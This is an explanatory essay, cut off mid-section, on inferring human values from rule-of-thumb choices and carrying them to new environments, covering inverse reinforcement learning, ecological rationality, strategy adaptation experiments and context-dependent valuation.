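# Inferring human values from rule-of-thumb choices and acting on them in a new environment

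## What does it mean to infer values from choices and use them elsewhere?

People make many everyday choices by rules of thumb, such as joining the shortest line at the checkout. Economists and AI researchers often infer what people want from such choices. They usually intend to use the answer in a different setting, for example to forecast how drivers would respond to an untried tax or to build a robot that can do a job in an unfamiliar house. But a rule of thumb works because of the surroundings in which people use it. A system that mistakes the rule for what people want can seem faultless while those surroundings stay the same, then go badly wrong when they change.

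### The vocabulary, at a checkout

A *heuristic* is a simple decision rule that ignores part of the available information. The shopper who joins the shortest line ignores how full the baskets are and how fast each cashier works. She uses the length of the line as a *cue*, an observable feature that indicates something else, in this case the wait. Her *environment* consists of the options, cues, payoffs and causal rules she faces. These include which tills are open, how long the lines are, and how the length of a line affects the wait.

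*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) defines the remaining terms. A *policy* π is a full description of what an agent does in each state. The shopper's policy is to join the shorter line if the lengths differ and the nearer one if they don't, and so on for every arrangement of tills. A *reward function* R assigns a number to each state or action and formally represents values. For a shopper who cares only about time, every minute in line counts −1. A *planner* p, which includes any heuristics and biases, turns the reward function into a policy, so that p(R) = π. The shopper's planner is her habit of counting heads. Any pair (p, R) that reproduces the observed policy is a *decomposition* of it.

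*Regret* is the value an agent loses by not acting optimally, measured by the true reward function R. If V\* is the value of the best possible policy and V is the value of the agent's policy, regret is V\* − V. A shopper who waits nine minutes in the short line when the long one would have taken four has a regret of five minutes.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. A bystander who watches the shopper for a week and concludes that she hates waiting is doing this informally. Another bystander could conclude from the same choices that she dislikes crowds, since short lines also have fewer people in them. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) studied the case where the behaviour is optimal. They treated this ambiguity as a central difficulty, because many reward functions can make the same policy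 optimal.

Real people are not optimal, so designers usually relax the assumption that they are. Under *Boltzmann rationality*, a person chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × value), so she chooses better actions more often. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she almost always picks the best action. With β = 1 and two lines of four and five minutes, a Boltzmann shopper joins the faster line about 73 times in 100. If the slower line takes nine minutes, she joins the faster one about 99 times in 100. The more time a mistake would waste, the less often she makes it, and her mistakes follow no other pattern. This seems a poor fit for a shopper who chooses a line by counting the people in it. As *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes, a perfectly Boltzmann agent would need a perfect estimate of every action's value, which is the information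 a heuristic lets people do without.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the environment where someone observed the choices and the environment where the system acts. The shopper faces one when she enters a new shop where the shortest line is always for the returns desk. *Transfer* means using a reward function learned in one environment to choose actions in another.

### Why designers infer a reward instead of copying

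Copying people's choices is easier than inferring their values. A designer can fit a policy directly to records of what people did in each state, without assuming that any of those actions were sensible. This is called imitation learning, or behavioural cloning. But the copied policy covers only the kinds of situation in the records, whereas a reward function can rank outcomes that nobody in the records faced. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

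Economists have relied on the same idea for decades. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world. The rate has varied so little that past behaviour gives almost no direct evidence of what people would do under a lower one. Gillingham and colleagues therefore used choices made under the high tax to estimate what Danish car owners want, then computed what they would do under other taxes. In the model, a lower tax on new cars together with a higher tax on fuel leaves most citizens better off, raises revenue and cuts emissions. In machine learning, Rawat and Rust cite Google Maps, where researchers inferred route preferences from 110 million trips. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) reports that this improved route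 quality by 16 to 24%.

A second motive is to do better than the person. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues on the AI Alignment Forum that a perfectly accurate model of human behaviour only lets a system mimic people. To do better, the system needs a model of the person's mistakes, which determines which parts of the behaviour to keep and which to discard. Christiano therefore considers the model of mistakes the main thing to get right.

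A reward inferred in one environment may not work well in another, even under favorable conditions. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) generated small artificial decision problems with 20 states and five actions, had a simulated demonstrator act in them, and tested each learning method in 1,000 new environments. They scored each method by its worst loss across those environments, so lower is better. After 100 demonstrations, a policy copied from one environment scored 15.1, while a reward inferred from one environment did worse, at 18.2. Only rewards inferred from demonstrations spread over ten quite different environments did well, scoring about 3.

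The reason is that, as Ng and Russell described, many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) write in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* that rewards that explain the same behaviour equally well can call for different behaviour in a new environment, so somebody has to choose among them. The demonstrator used by Villin and colleagues was designed to be noisily optimal, with a noise level given to the learner, and used no rules of thumb.

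### The canteen

A diner in canteen A chooses dishes by a rule of thumb: take the green one. The canteen offers dishes in pairs, one green and one not. Over 100 pairs she takes the green dish every time, and it is the healthier dish in 90 of them.

Two readings fit every choice she made. On the health reading, she values health and uses colour as a cue for it. In the notation above, this pairs a reward for health with a planner that goes by colour. On the greenness reading, she values greenness for its own sake, which pairs a reward for greenness with a planner that picks the best option, here the greenest dish. Both pairs lead to the policy "take the green dish".

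A system now orders for her in canteen B, where the green dish is the healthier one in only 20 pairs out of 100, down from 90 in canteen A. A green dish in B might be pesto with a lot of cream in it. Suppose she wants health. A system acting on the greenness reading orders the healthier dish 90 times in A and 20 times in B. A system that acts on the health reading and can measure health from nutrition labels orders it every time in both.

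The opposite error is also possible. If she wanted greenness, the system with the nutrition labels gets her the dish she wants 90 times in A and 20 times in B. It overrides a harmless taste to pursue a goal she never had.

| Pairs out of 100 in which she gets what she wants | She wants health: A | She wants health: B | She wants greenness: A | She wants greenness: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System maximises greenness | 90 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
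| System maximises health | 100 | 100 | 90 | 20 |

If each pair is worth one point of value, the wrong interpretation causes 10 points of regret in A and 80 in B. The two systems order the same dish nine times out of ten in A, so a designer who tests only there will see little sign of a problem.

The labels matter too. A system might know that she wants health but be unable to measure it, and know only how often green dishes are the healthier ones in B. It would then do best to avoid green, and would be right 80 times. If it also kept her cue, it would be right 20 times.

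A system that copied her would also take the green dish every time, matching the top row of the table, so inferring the wrong reward has no advantage over copying here. It may well be worse, because the copier only picks from the two dishes offered, while a system that maximises greenness and can influence the menu would seek out the greenest thing in the kitchen.

A standard method would not stay undecided between the two readings. Suppose a designer assumes Boltzmann rationality, treats the health gap as the same size in every pair, and asks which reward better explains the 100 choices in A. With a large enough β, a reward for greenness gives all 100 choices a probability arbitrarily close to 1. Under a reward for health, the ten pairs in which she took the less healthy dish have to count as mistakes. The best fit is then a β of about 2.2, at which she picks the healthier dish 90% of the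 time, and the probability of her exact record is 0.9⁹⁰ × 0.1¹⁰, or roughly one in 130 trillion. The method therefore settles on greenness with near certainty. If she wants health, the method gets this wrong because the designer's planner did not include colour as a cue.

Watching her for longer may not reveal what she values. If she keeps taking the green dish in canteen B, she may love green, or she may want healthy food and not yet have adjusted her habit to the new kitchen. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that we cannot resolve such cases even with complete knowledge of someone's policy, unless we also assume something about what counts as a value and what counts as a mistake.

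A system can predict a person's choices well without having found the right value. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, mention a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict each cigarette and still miss what this person values. Steinhardt and Evans, writing on the AI Alignment Forum, imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks would predict 99% of the days correctly.

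### What can fail to carry over

When a system does badly in canteen B, the fault may lie with the heuristic, with the diner's valuation, or with the system's inference.

The heuristic can fail even when no machine is involved. If the diner goes to canteen B herself and takes the green dish out of habit, she eats the healthier meal 20 times in 100, although what she wants hasn't changed. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, note that automatic responses can beat deliberate ones where the environment is fairly predictable and people have had practice in it. She has neither advantage in canteen B. A system that had understood what she wants could help her a good deal here by choosing differently than she does.

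How much she values health may change instead. Perhaps canteen A is at her office and canteen B is at a holiday resort, where she would rather have something rich. Even if the system inferred her values perfectly in A and measures health without error in B, it will still bring her a hundred lunches she doesn't want, so better labels would not help. If she starts taking the other dish in B, an observer cannot tell from that alone whether she has stopped caring about health or has learned that green no longer signals it.

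The inference can fail even when the person uses no heuristic and wants the same thing throughout. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that must fetch a box large enough for toys. In every comparison the human judges, the large box is red and the small one is blue. The human chooses by size, but the learned reward can fit the data perfectly by tracking colour, and may then favour a small red box over a large blue one. This case closely resembles the canteen, except that the diner may herself choose by colour.

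Tien, He and colleagues (2022) measured how bad this can get in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They generated comparisons from a known reward, so the values behind them stayed fixed, and trained on 52,326 of them. For a simulated robot that scratches a patient's itch, the learned reward correctly ranked two attempts in 92.8% of new comparisons. But the robot that maximised it succeeded only 1.3% of the time, compared with 97.0% for a robot that maximised the true reward. In a feeding task, most recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front, and the learned reward tracked the signed gap between spoon and mouth instead of the distance. It therefore scored a spoon behind the patient's head higher than a spoon in the mouth. Even without a change of environment, maximising the learned reward took the robot into positions that the comparisons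 had hardly covered.

Failures can also occur together. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a smart pantry that restocks a kitchen according to what its owner eats. The owner cannot resist crisps and so has always bought only a few small bags, which works as long as the owner does the shopping. The pantry detects that the crisps are being eaten and orders large bags, then more of them. It wrongly infers that the owner wants more crisps from the fact that the owner eats them, and its orders change the kitchen in which the owner's rule used to work.

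Safely applying values inferred in canteen A to canteen B therefore means answering several questions. Why do heuristics work in some environments and fail in others, and do people's valuations change with the menu? How much can an observer learn from behaviour alone, and if the observer somehow knew the heuristic, would the inferred values then carry over? Do richer models of the heuristic improve the inferred values, or only the predictions? There is already some evidence from taxi drivers, pension savers and users of recommendation algorithms. The remaining practical questions are which observations could distinguish a value from a rule of thumb, what a system should do while it is still unsure, and when values inferred from heuristic choices stay valid.

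## Why does a heuristic work in one environment and fail in another?

A heuristic leaves information out, so its success depends on how little the missing information matters where someone uses it. Take a fielder running to catch a ball. In principle the player could work out the landing spot from the ball's speed, angle and spin, and from the wind. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, describe a simpler rule that players use: look at the ball, run, and adjust your speed so that the angle of your gaze stays constant. The player arrives where the ball comes down without ever computing the spot. In this form the rule works only if the ball is already high in the air. (An onlooker who assumed that people always choose what they value might conclude that fielders enjoy looking up at a constant angle.)

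*Ecological rationality* is the fit between a heuristic and the structure of the environment. *The environment matters* (Kämmer, Gaissmaier and Czienskowski, 2013) traces the idea to Herbert Simon, who in 1956 treated thinking as an adaptation to the environment. Simon had already proposed that people *satisfice*, meaning that they set a standard and take the first option that meets it. He attributed this partly to their limited minds and partly to the tasks they face. Chess, for example, has an optimal sequence of moves, but neither people nor computers can find it.

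According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, the word "heuristic" then got a bad name. From the 1970s, Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and their collaborators ran experiments and used heuristics mostly to explain people's errors. In 1999, Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and their research group returned to Simon's view in *Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart*. They described the mind as an "adaptive toolbox" of rules, each suited to some environments and not others, and wrote the rules down as exact procedures that anyone could run on data.

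### Take-the-best, step by step

Their best-known rule, *take-the-best*, predicts which of two options scores higher on something the chooser cannot see directly. Each cue has the value 1 if it points to a high score and 0 if it doesn't. A cue's *validity* is the share of correct predictions it gives when it differs between the two options, R/(R + W), where R is the number of right predictions and W the number of wrong ones. The chooser proceeds as follows:

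1. Look up the most valid cue for both options.
2. If only one option has a 1, stop looking. Otherwise go to the next most valid cue and repeat.
3. Choose the option with the 1. If no cue separates the options, guess.

*One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) illustrates this with homelessness in American cities. The most valid of its six cues is whether a city has rent control, with a validity of 0.90. Los Angeles has rent control and Chicago doesn't, so take-the-best correctly predicts more homelessness in Los Angeles. Neither Chicago nor New Orleans has it, so the rule uses the second cue, a shortage of vacant housing, and correctly picks Chicago. Between Chicago and New York, it wrongly picks New York because New York has rent control. Chicago had 6,618 homeless people per million and New York had 5,024.

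The natural alternative to take-the-best is *weighted adding*, in which a person looks up every cue, multiplies each value by a weight for its importance, and chooses the option with the larger sum. Suppose three cues have weights of 4, 2 and 1. Option A has only the first cue, and option B has the other two. Take-the-best chooses A after checking only the first cue. Weighted adding gives A four points and B three, so it also chooses A.

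With these weights the two rules always agree. Each weight is larger than the sum of those after it, so the option favoured by the first cue that distinguishes the options wins even if every later cue favours the other. Psychologists call such an environment *non-compensatory*, because the minor cues together can't make up for a major one. Gigerenzer and colleagues explain that no weighted sum can predict better than take-the-best in such an environment, provided that take-the-best looks up the cues in order of weight.

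If the weights are instead 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, take-the-best still chooses A, but B has the higher total, 2.1 to 1.2. If those weights describe the environment correctly, choosing A is a mistake.

Such conflicts are uncommon. Three cues allow 28 pairings of different options, and with these nearly equal weights the two rules disagree on only this one. With six cues of exactly equal weight, take-the-best picks the option with the smaller total in 286 of 2,016 pairings, or 14%. An observer therefore often cannot tell from someone's choices which rule she is using. She may not notice that she is using the wrong rule either, since it seldom leads her to a worse option.

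But the pairings people actually meet need not be typical. Kämmer and colleagues asked participants to pick the more profitable of two oil-drilling sites and built two versions of the task. In one, weighted adding was right 88% of the time and take-the-best 62%. In the other, the figures were reversed. Each cue had the same validity in both versions, from 78% for the best cue to 53% for the worst, but the versions differed in which combinations of cues came up. A person could know how reliable every cue was, move from one version to the other, and find that her rule worked much less well. The change in the canteen example was cruder, because the cue itself became unreliable.

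### How ignoring information can improve predictions

Non-compensatory weights explain why take-the-best can match weighted adding, but not why it often did better when researchers tested it on real data.

Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1999) compared the methods in 20 environments. The tasks included predicting house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall, and drop-out rates in Chicago schools, and involved 11 to 395 objects and 3 to 19 cues. They fitted each method to half of the objects and tested it on the other half. On the new objects, take-the-best chose correctly in 71% of pairs, simply counting the favourable cues in 69%, and multiple regression, which estimates the best weights from the data, in 68%. Take-the-best looked up 2.4 cues on average, while the other two used all the cues, an average of 7.7. Gigerenzer and Brighton recall that when they asked audiences of experienced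 decision theorists to predict the result, the audiences typically expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression, and nobody expected it to do better.

Only four of the 20 environments had non-compensatory weights, so these can't be most of the explanation. A clue is that regression did best on the half of the data the researchers had fitted it to, but lost its lead on the other half. It had *overfitted*, meaning it had picked up chance patterns in the sample along with the real one.

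Statisticians describe the trade-off by splitting a method's expected squared error into parts:

expected error = bias² + variance + noise

If a method is fitted to many samples from the same environment, its bias is how far its average prediction is from the truth, and its variance is how much its predictions differ from sample to sample. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method can predict. For example, a simple rule with a bias of 3 and a variance of 1 has an error of 3² + 1 = 10 before noise. A flexible method with no bias does worse in a small sample if its variance there is 16. With four times as much data, each variance falls to about a quarter, and the flexible method does better, with an error of about 4 compared with 9.25 for the simple rule.

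Take-the-best has low variance because it estimates only the order of the cues and ignores how they correlate with each other. This fits Hutchinson and Gigerenzer's (2005) finding that it nearly always beat more complex methods when there were few cities to learn from. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, take this as a reason to expect heuristics in creatures that have to judge from limited data. But in the same 20 environments, a Bayesian network, a statistical model that estimates which cues depend on each other, was on average up to three percentage points more accurate than take-the-best, though it took days to compute.

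These results are evidence only that simple rules can work on new cases from the same environment. The cities used for testing were a random half of the same list, so the cues were about as valid there as in the half used for fitting. Low variance makes a rule less sensitive to the accidents of a small sample, but it doesn't help if rent control stops going together with homelessness. A rule that relies on one cue then has no other cue to use.

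### Do people change rules when the payoffs change?

People could still avoid a heuristic's failures if they changed their rule whenever the environment changed. Psychologists have tested this mostly with simulated stock markets. A participant sees several companies and can pay to uncover cues about each, such as whether turnover has grown. She then buys a share and learns how it did. If many of her choices match take-the-best in cases where the rules predict different choices, the researchers classify her as using it. Rieskamp (2008) points out in *The importance of learning when making inferences* that this is only an interpretation, since nobody observes the rule itself.

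Bröder (2003) kept the price of a cue the same and varied the payoffs. This favoured weighted adding in environments where the extra accuracy from more cues was worth their price, but not in others. *Challenging some common beliefs* (Bröder and Newell, 2008) combines that study with similar ones, covering 11 conditions in which the task was new to the participants. Across these conditions, the higher the payoff from take-the-best relative to weighted adding, the more people used it, with a correlation of 0.83. Most people used a suitable rule, but in every condition a sizeable minority did not.

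People do not seem to work out the suitable rule in advance. In an experiment by Newell, Weston and Shanks (2003), 24 people chose between shares 180 times. Each of six cues cost a penny and a correct choice earned seven pence, so buying all six left a profit of at most a penny, while guessing would earn 3.5 pence on average. Rieskamp reanalysed the data and found that participants nevertheless slightly favoured weighted adding at first, and came to favour take-the-best only with experience. Kämmer and colleagues also concluded that weighted adding was people's default, because their participants did better at first in the version of the oil-drilling task that suited it.

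Bröder and Schiffer (2006) tested what happens when the environment changes after people have settled on a rule. Their 120 participants chose among three shares, each described by four cues, and paid 4% of the eventual gain for each piece of information. They made 80 choices in an environment that favoured one of the two rules, then another 80. For half of them, the payoffs changed between the two phases to favour the other rule, and half of that group received a hint that something had changed. The table gives the results of Rieskamp's reanalysis.

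| Share of people using the rule that paid best | First 80 choices | Second 80, same environment | Second 80, after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best pays best | 79% | 77% | 65% |
| Weighted adding pays best | 58% | 70% | 27% |

The fairest comparison is between newcomers and people who had first learned in another environment, after both groups had made 80 choices in the current one. Where weighted adding worked best, 58% of newcomers used it, compared with only 27% of people who had first learned that take-the-best worked. The gap is large, though the exact figures are uncertain because there were about 30 people in each group. The hint made little difference. Bröder and Newell report that people even kept using the old routine after switching to a similar but different task.

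The two analyses disagree about which rule is harder to give up. In the table, people abandon weighted adding fairly readily but persist with take-the-best. Bröder and Newell instead describe people as somewhat more likely to keep using weighted adding and related rules after they stop being useful. Both conclusions come from the same experiment, but Bröder and Schiffer compared the choices with several rules that combine cues, while Rieskamp used only one. He therefore classified fewer people as combining cues and more as using take-the-best. Rieskamp leaves open which classification is right. The finding that people are slow to adapt seems fairly secure, but the rule an analyst attributes to them depends on which rules the analyst considered.

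### Why old rules persist

Bröder and Schiffer thought that people deliberate about a new task, settle on a rule, and then apply it routinely without checking whether it still works. Rieskamp argues that slow learning is enough to explain the results. His account uses *strategy-selection learning theory*, which he had developed with Otto in 2006. In this theory a person has an expectancy q for each rule she knows, and she uses rule i with probability

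p(i) = q(i) / (sum of q over all her rules)

After each choice, she adds the payoff to the expectancy of the rule she used and leaves the other rules' expectancies unchanged. Her initial expectancies reflect what she brings to the task.

A made-up case shows how this produces a routine. Suppose that after a long run of success her expectancy is 900 for take-the-best and 100 for weighted adding, so she uses weighted adding one time in ten. Then the environment changes, and weighted adding now earns 10 points per choice while take-the-best earns 5. Because she uses take-the-best nine times as often, its expectancy grows by an average of 4.5 points on the next choice, while that of weighted adding grows by 1. Her chance of using the better rule rises from 10% to about 10.04%. With these payoffs, she would need more than 2,000 choices to become equally likely to use either rule.

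In the experiment, Rieskamp identifies two reasons she is slow to switch to the better rule. She seldom tries it, so she has few chances to discover that it is better. The old rule has also built up many past successes, which the new one has to match.

Some evidence favours the learning account. In environments that stayed the same, people moved towards the better rule gradually, over many blocks of 20 choices. If they had deliberated at the start and then followed a routine, their choices should have fit the better rule early on. The hint's weak effect also fits Rieskamp's theory better, since a warning ought to make people deliberate again.

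But the theory predicts that people adapt more slowly than they did. With parameter values fitted to the participants, weighted adding would become the more likely rule about 180 choices after the change, and the participants were already moving toward it faster than that. Rieskamp then added forgetting to the theory. Expectancies fade by an average of 7% per choice, so a payoff loses about half its influence after ten choices. This version matched the slow drift away from the old rule more closely, but for 90 of the 120 people the improvement was too small to justify the extra parameter. Both versions gave an average probability of 0.58 to the choices people made, compared with 0.33 for guessing among three shares, which leaves much of what individuals did unexplained.

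More recent research also finds that a person's history matters. Jain, Callaway and colleagues (2022), in *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies*, had people plan routes through a web of hidden gains and losses. Clicking a location revealed its gain or loss and cost a dollar, so the clicks showed what a person considered, in what order, and when she stopped. The researchers distinguished 79 planning strategies and found that which one a person used depended on the environment, what she had learned so far and individual differences. One participant began by checking two immediate outcomes and by the last round was checking three final destinations, where the largest gains and losses lay.

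People may learn how readily to switch between decision rules. *Balancing Cognitive Flexibility and Stability* (2026) reports that 412 people chose to switch between tasks more often if they had earlier earned more for doing well just after a switch. This evidence is indirect, because switching tasks differs from giving up a decision rule. Still, it suggests that someone whose environment has never rewarded a change of approach will be slow to try one.

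### How would anyone know which environment they are in?

If every heuristic suits only some environments, people need a way to tell which one they face. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz (2014) argues in *Cognitive success* that the theory of ecological rationality does not supply one. He finds that some of Todd and Gigerenzer's guidelines for matching heuristics to environments require knowledge the chooser is unlikely to have. One guideline recommends choosing the option you recognise if recognition is right more than half the time, but people can find that out only afterwards. Other guidelines are not reliably true. For example, take-the-best is supposed to do well where cues overlap heavily, but Schurz and Thorn constructed environments where cues overlap and weighted adding does better, and others where cues don't overlap and take-the-best does better.

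Schurz also sees a dilemma here. If a complete list assigned the best rule to every environment, following it would be a single method that works everywhere, which contradicts ecological rationality. According to results in formal learning theory, no such list can exist, because no method of prediction is the best of all possible methods in every environment. But people do cope with changing environments, and defenders of ecological rationality need to explain how.

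People may not need to recognise the environment if they can keep track of which heuristics work, a process called strategy-selection learning. Gigerenzer and colleagues cite an experiment by Rieskamp and Otto in which participants judged which of two companies deserved a loan and learned just from being told whether they were right. When take-the-best determined the correct answer in about 90% of cases, participants' choices came to agree with it more often over time. When weighted adding determined the answer, their choices came to agree with take-the-best less often.

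Schurz develops this answer into *meta-induction*, which means choosing among methods by their past success. The simplest version copies whichever method has done best so far, but it can fail if the best method keeps changing. A more careful version weights each available method by how much better it has done than the chooser's own combined predictions. In any environment, this version predicts at least as well in the long run as the best method available to the chooser, though it may do a little worse in the short run.

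Bröder and Newell discuss a different possibility, that there are no separate rules to choose between. A person might always gather evidence until she has enough to decide. With a low threshold, she stops at the first cue that distinguishes the options and appears to use take-the-best, while with a high threshold she appears to weigh everything. The existing data were not enough to tell which description is correct. On this view she doesn't have to select a rule, but she must still set her threshold to suit the environment, so much of Schurz's problem remains.

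Learning from success seems the best of these answers, but it has a drawback that matters to anyone observing the learner. It works only after the environment has changed, and only if the learner gets feedback. Participants in the stock market saw what the shares had paid after every choice, and many still hadn't adapted after 80 rounds. A diner who picks green dishes for her health gets no such feedback, so her old rule could easily last for years.

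### Choices left over from an earlier environment

The researchers set the goal in these experiments, an advantage observers seldom have elsewhere. They paid participants for picking profitable shares, so it is reasonable to assume that participants wanted profitable shares both before and after the change. Yet 73% of those who moved to the environment favouring weighted adding were still choosing mostly by take-the-best. An observer who saw only these later choices, and assumed that people choose well by their own standards, would conclude that these participants cared about the top cue for its own sake.

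The newcomers and the people who had come from elsewhere faced the same payoffs and presumably wanted the same thing, but the newcomers were about twice as likely to weigh all the cues. An observer who compared the two groups without knowing their histories would probably conclude that they had different tastes.

Pooling all of a person's choices does not help either. Suppose someone keeps using take-the-best for 45 choices after the environment changes, then uses weighted adding for the remaining 35. An analyst who goes by the majority would say that she uses take-the-best, although she has adapted. Rieskamp makes this criticism of Bröder and Schiffer's classification. An observer who follows her choices over time will see minor cues begin to sway them about halfway through, and may decide that she has come to care about more things, when she still wants money and has only learned a better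 way to get it.

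## Do people's valuations themselves depend on the environment?

In the stock-market experiments, people wanted money throughout and were only slow to change the rule they used to get it. But how much an option seems worth can also depend on where a person came across it. *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making* (Klein, Ullsperger and Jocham, 2017) gives the example of someone who usually eats in mediocre restaurants, where a medium-quality wine is the best on the list. She has also tried a better wine, but only alongside other very good ones. In a new restaurant that serves both, she may order the medium one. If she wants quality, an observer who infers her values from that choice will rank the two wines in the wrong order.

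Psychologists study this with experiments in two phases. In the learning phase, a participant sees abstract symbols in fixed pairs. She chooses from each pair many times and learns by trial and error which symbol pays more often. In the *transfer phase*, she chooses between symbols from different pairs.

In one of Klein and colleagues' experiments, participants learned to choose symbol A, which paid out 60% of the time, over B, which paid out 10% of the time. They also learned to choose C, which paid out 80% of the time, over D, which paid out 70% of the time. When they first had to choose between A and C, they tended to pick A, even though it paid out less often. In two other experiments, two symbols each paid out 80% of the time, but participants had learned about one alongside a symbol that paid out 20% of the time and the other alongside one that paid out 60% of the time. They preferred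 the symbol with the poorer partner. Confusion over the new pairings wouldn't explain these preferences, because confused participants would have guessed. Klein and colleagues conclude that people learn how much better an option is than its usual alternative. A's payout rate was 50 percentage points higher than its partner's, while C's was only 10 points higher.

### Range adaptation

A related idea, *range adaptation*, applies when the stakes differ in size. A person judges an outcome by where it falls between the worst and best outcomes of its context. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, give the formula

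adapted reward = (r − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)

where r is the outcome, and r_min and r_max are the worst and best outcomes in that context. Winning $1 scores 1 if the possible outcomes were $0 and $1, but 0 if they were $1 and $10.

Suppose each symbol in a poor pair gives one point or nothing, and each symbol in a rich pair gives ten points or nothing. In each pair, one symbol gives points 75% of the time and the other 25% of the time.

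| Symbol | Average payoff in points | Average adapted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rich pair, pays 75% of the time | 7.5 | 0.75 |
| Rich pair, pays 25% of the time | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Poor pair, pays 75% of the time | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Poor pair, pays 25% of the time | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Someone who remembers only the adapted rewards chooses perfectly as long as the symbols stay in their original pairs. If she must choose between the better symbol of the poor pair and the worse symbol of the rich pair, she picks the first, which earns 1.75 fewer points on average. She is also indifferent between the two better symbols, although one earns ten times as many points as the other.

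Neurons can fire only so fast, and using their whole range for the outcomes at hand makes small differences easier to detect, which may be why the brain works this way. *Context-dependent outcome encoding in human reinforcement learning* argues that encoding outcomes this way may be efficient but makes it harder to apply what one has learned to new situations. Like the heuristics in the previous section, range adaptation therefore suits an environment where the same options always appear together.

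Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018), in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, had 60 people choose between paired symbols for real money. Some pairs had a prize of €1 and others a prize of 10 cents, with matching pairs for losses. In the transfer phase, people chose the better symbol of the 10-cent pair 71% of the times it appeared, although it paid only 7.5 cents on average. They chose the worse symbol of the €1 pair, which paid 25 cents on average, only 41% of the time. They also chose the lower-paying symbol more often when the two appeared together. They even chose a symbol that lost 2.5 cents on average more often than one that gained 2.5 cents.

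But participants did not ignore the size of the prize altogether, and learned somewhat better when the stakes were higher. A mixture fitted their choices best:

learned reward = ω × adapted reward + (1 − ω) × actual reward

Here ω is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a person gives to the adapted reward. Even a modest weight is enough to reverse a preference. In euros, the worse symbol of the €1 pair has an average learned reward of 0.25 whatever the weight, while the better symbol of the 10-cent pair has 0.75ω + 0.075(1 − ω), which is larger once ω exceeds about 0.26. Molinaro and Collins reanalysed the data with a mathematically equivalent model and estimated an average weight of 0.55.

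### The same choices in eleven countries

*Comparing experience- and description-based economic preferences across 11 countries* (Anllo, Bavard and colleagues, 2024) reports results from the one-point and ten-point version with 561 people in countries including the United States, Japan, Morocco and India. During learning, people chose the better symbol about 80% of the time in both kinds of pair, although its advantage was ten times as large in the ten-point pairs. They then chose among new pairings without feedback, and finally made the same choices with the odds and prizes written out.

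| New pairing, better option first | Chose the better option, from experience | Chose the better option, from a description |
|---|---|---|
| 75% chance of 10 points, or 25% chance of 1 | 70% | 90% |
| 75% chance of 10 points, or 75% chance of 1 | 56% | 90% |
| 25% chance of 10 points, or 75% chance of 1 | 33% | 60% |

The second row may be the most surprising. Both options have the same chance of paying, and one pays ten times as much, yet people who had learned from experience chose the higher-paying one only slightly more than half the time.

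In the last row, people in every country chose the better option less than half the time when they learned from experience, and the countries did not differ reliably. Dislike of risk can't explain this, because most of the same people took the riskier option when they could read the odds. Simple inattention can't explain it either, because the pattern remained after the researchers excluded 124 people who had made at least one obviously bad choice among the described gambles. The participants were mostly young and university-educated, so the study covers a narrow group within each country.

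These figures also show how inferring values from choices can go wrong. Suppose an observer sees only the learning phase, knows how often each symbol yields points, and assumes Boltzmann rationality with the same β throughout. Because the success rate is 80% in both kinds of pair, she infers the same difference in value in both, and concludes that ten points are worth no more to these people than one point. She would then predict rates of 80%, 50% and 20% for the three rows of the table, which isn't far from the 70%, 56% and 33% observed when people chose from experience. She has predicted their choices in a new environment fairly well, but if they were trying to collect points, she is badly wrong about what they wanted. Her predictions would also fail if people were given the odds in writing.

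### Rival explanations: goals and habits

Other researchers have found similar reversals. Molinaro and Collins reanalysed an earlier set of experiments with 800 people, who chose the better option in the critical pairing 42% of the time. They also reanalysed Gold and colleagues' data from 75 people, whose critical choices were between a symbol that usually avoided a loss and a better one that occasionally won. They chose the better symbol about 40% of the time. Of those 75 people, 47 had schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder, so that figure alone is weak evidence about people in general.

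Molinaro and Collins think that a simpler process than range adaptation may explain such results. Someone who wants the best ice cream orders chocolate, then notices that the cart also sells pistachio, which she likes more. She enjoys the chocolate less because she has failed at what she set out to do. In their model, a person adds a reward for reaching her goal to the reward from the outcome itself:

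learned reward = ω × goal reward + (1 − ω) × actual reward

The goal reward is 1 if she chose the best option available and 0 otherwise, with the actual reward put on the same scale.

To separate the two explanations, they gave 50 people two sets of three symbols, worth about 14, 50 and 86 points in each set. Sometimes all three symbols in a set appeared together, and sometimes only two did. The 50-point symbol often appeared with just the 14-point symbol in one set, and with just the 86-point symbol in the other. It was therefore the best symbol available in half of its appearances in the first set, and never in the second.

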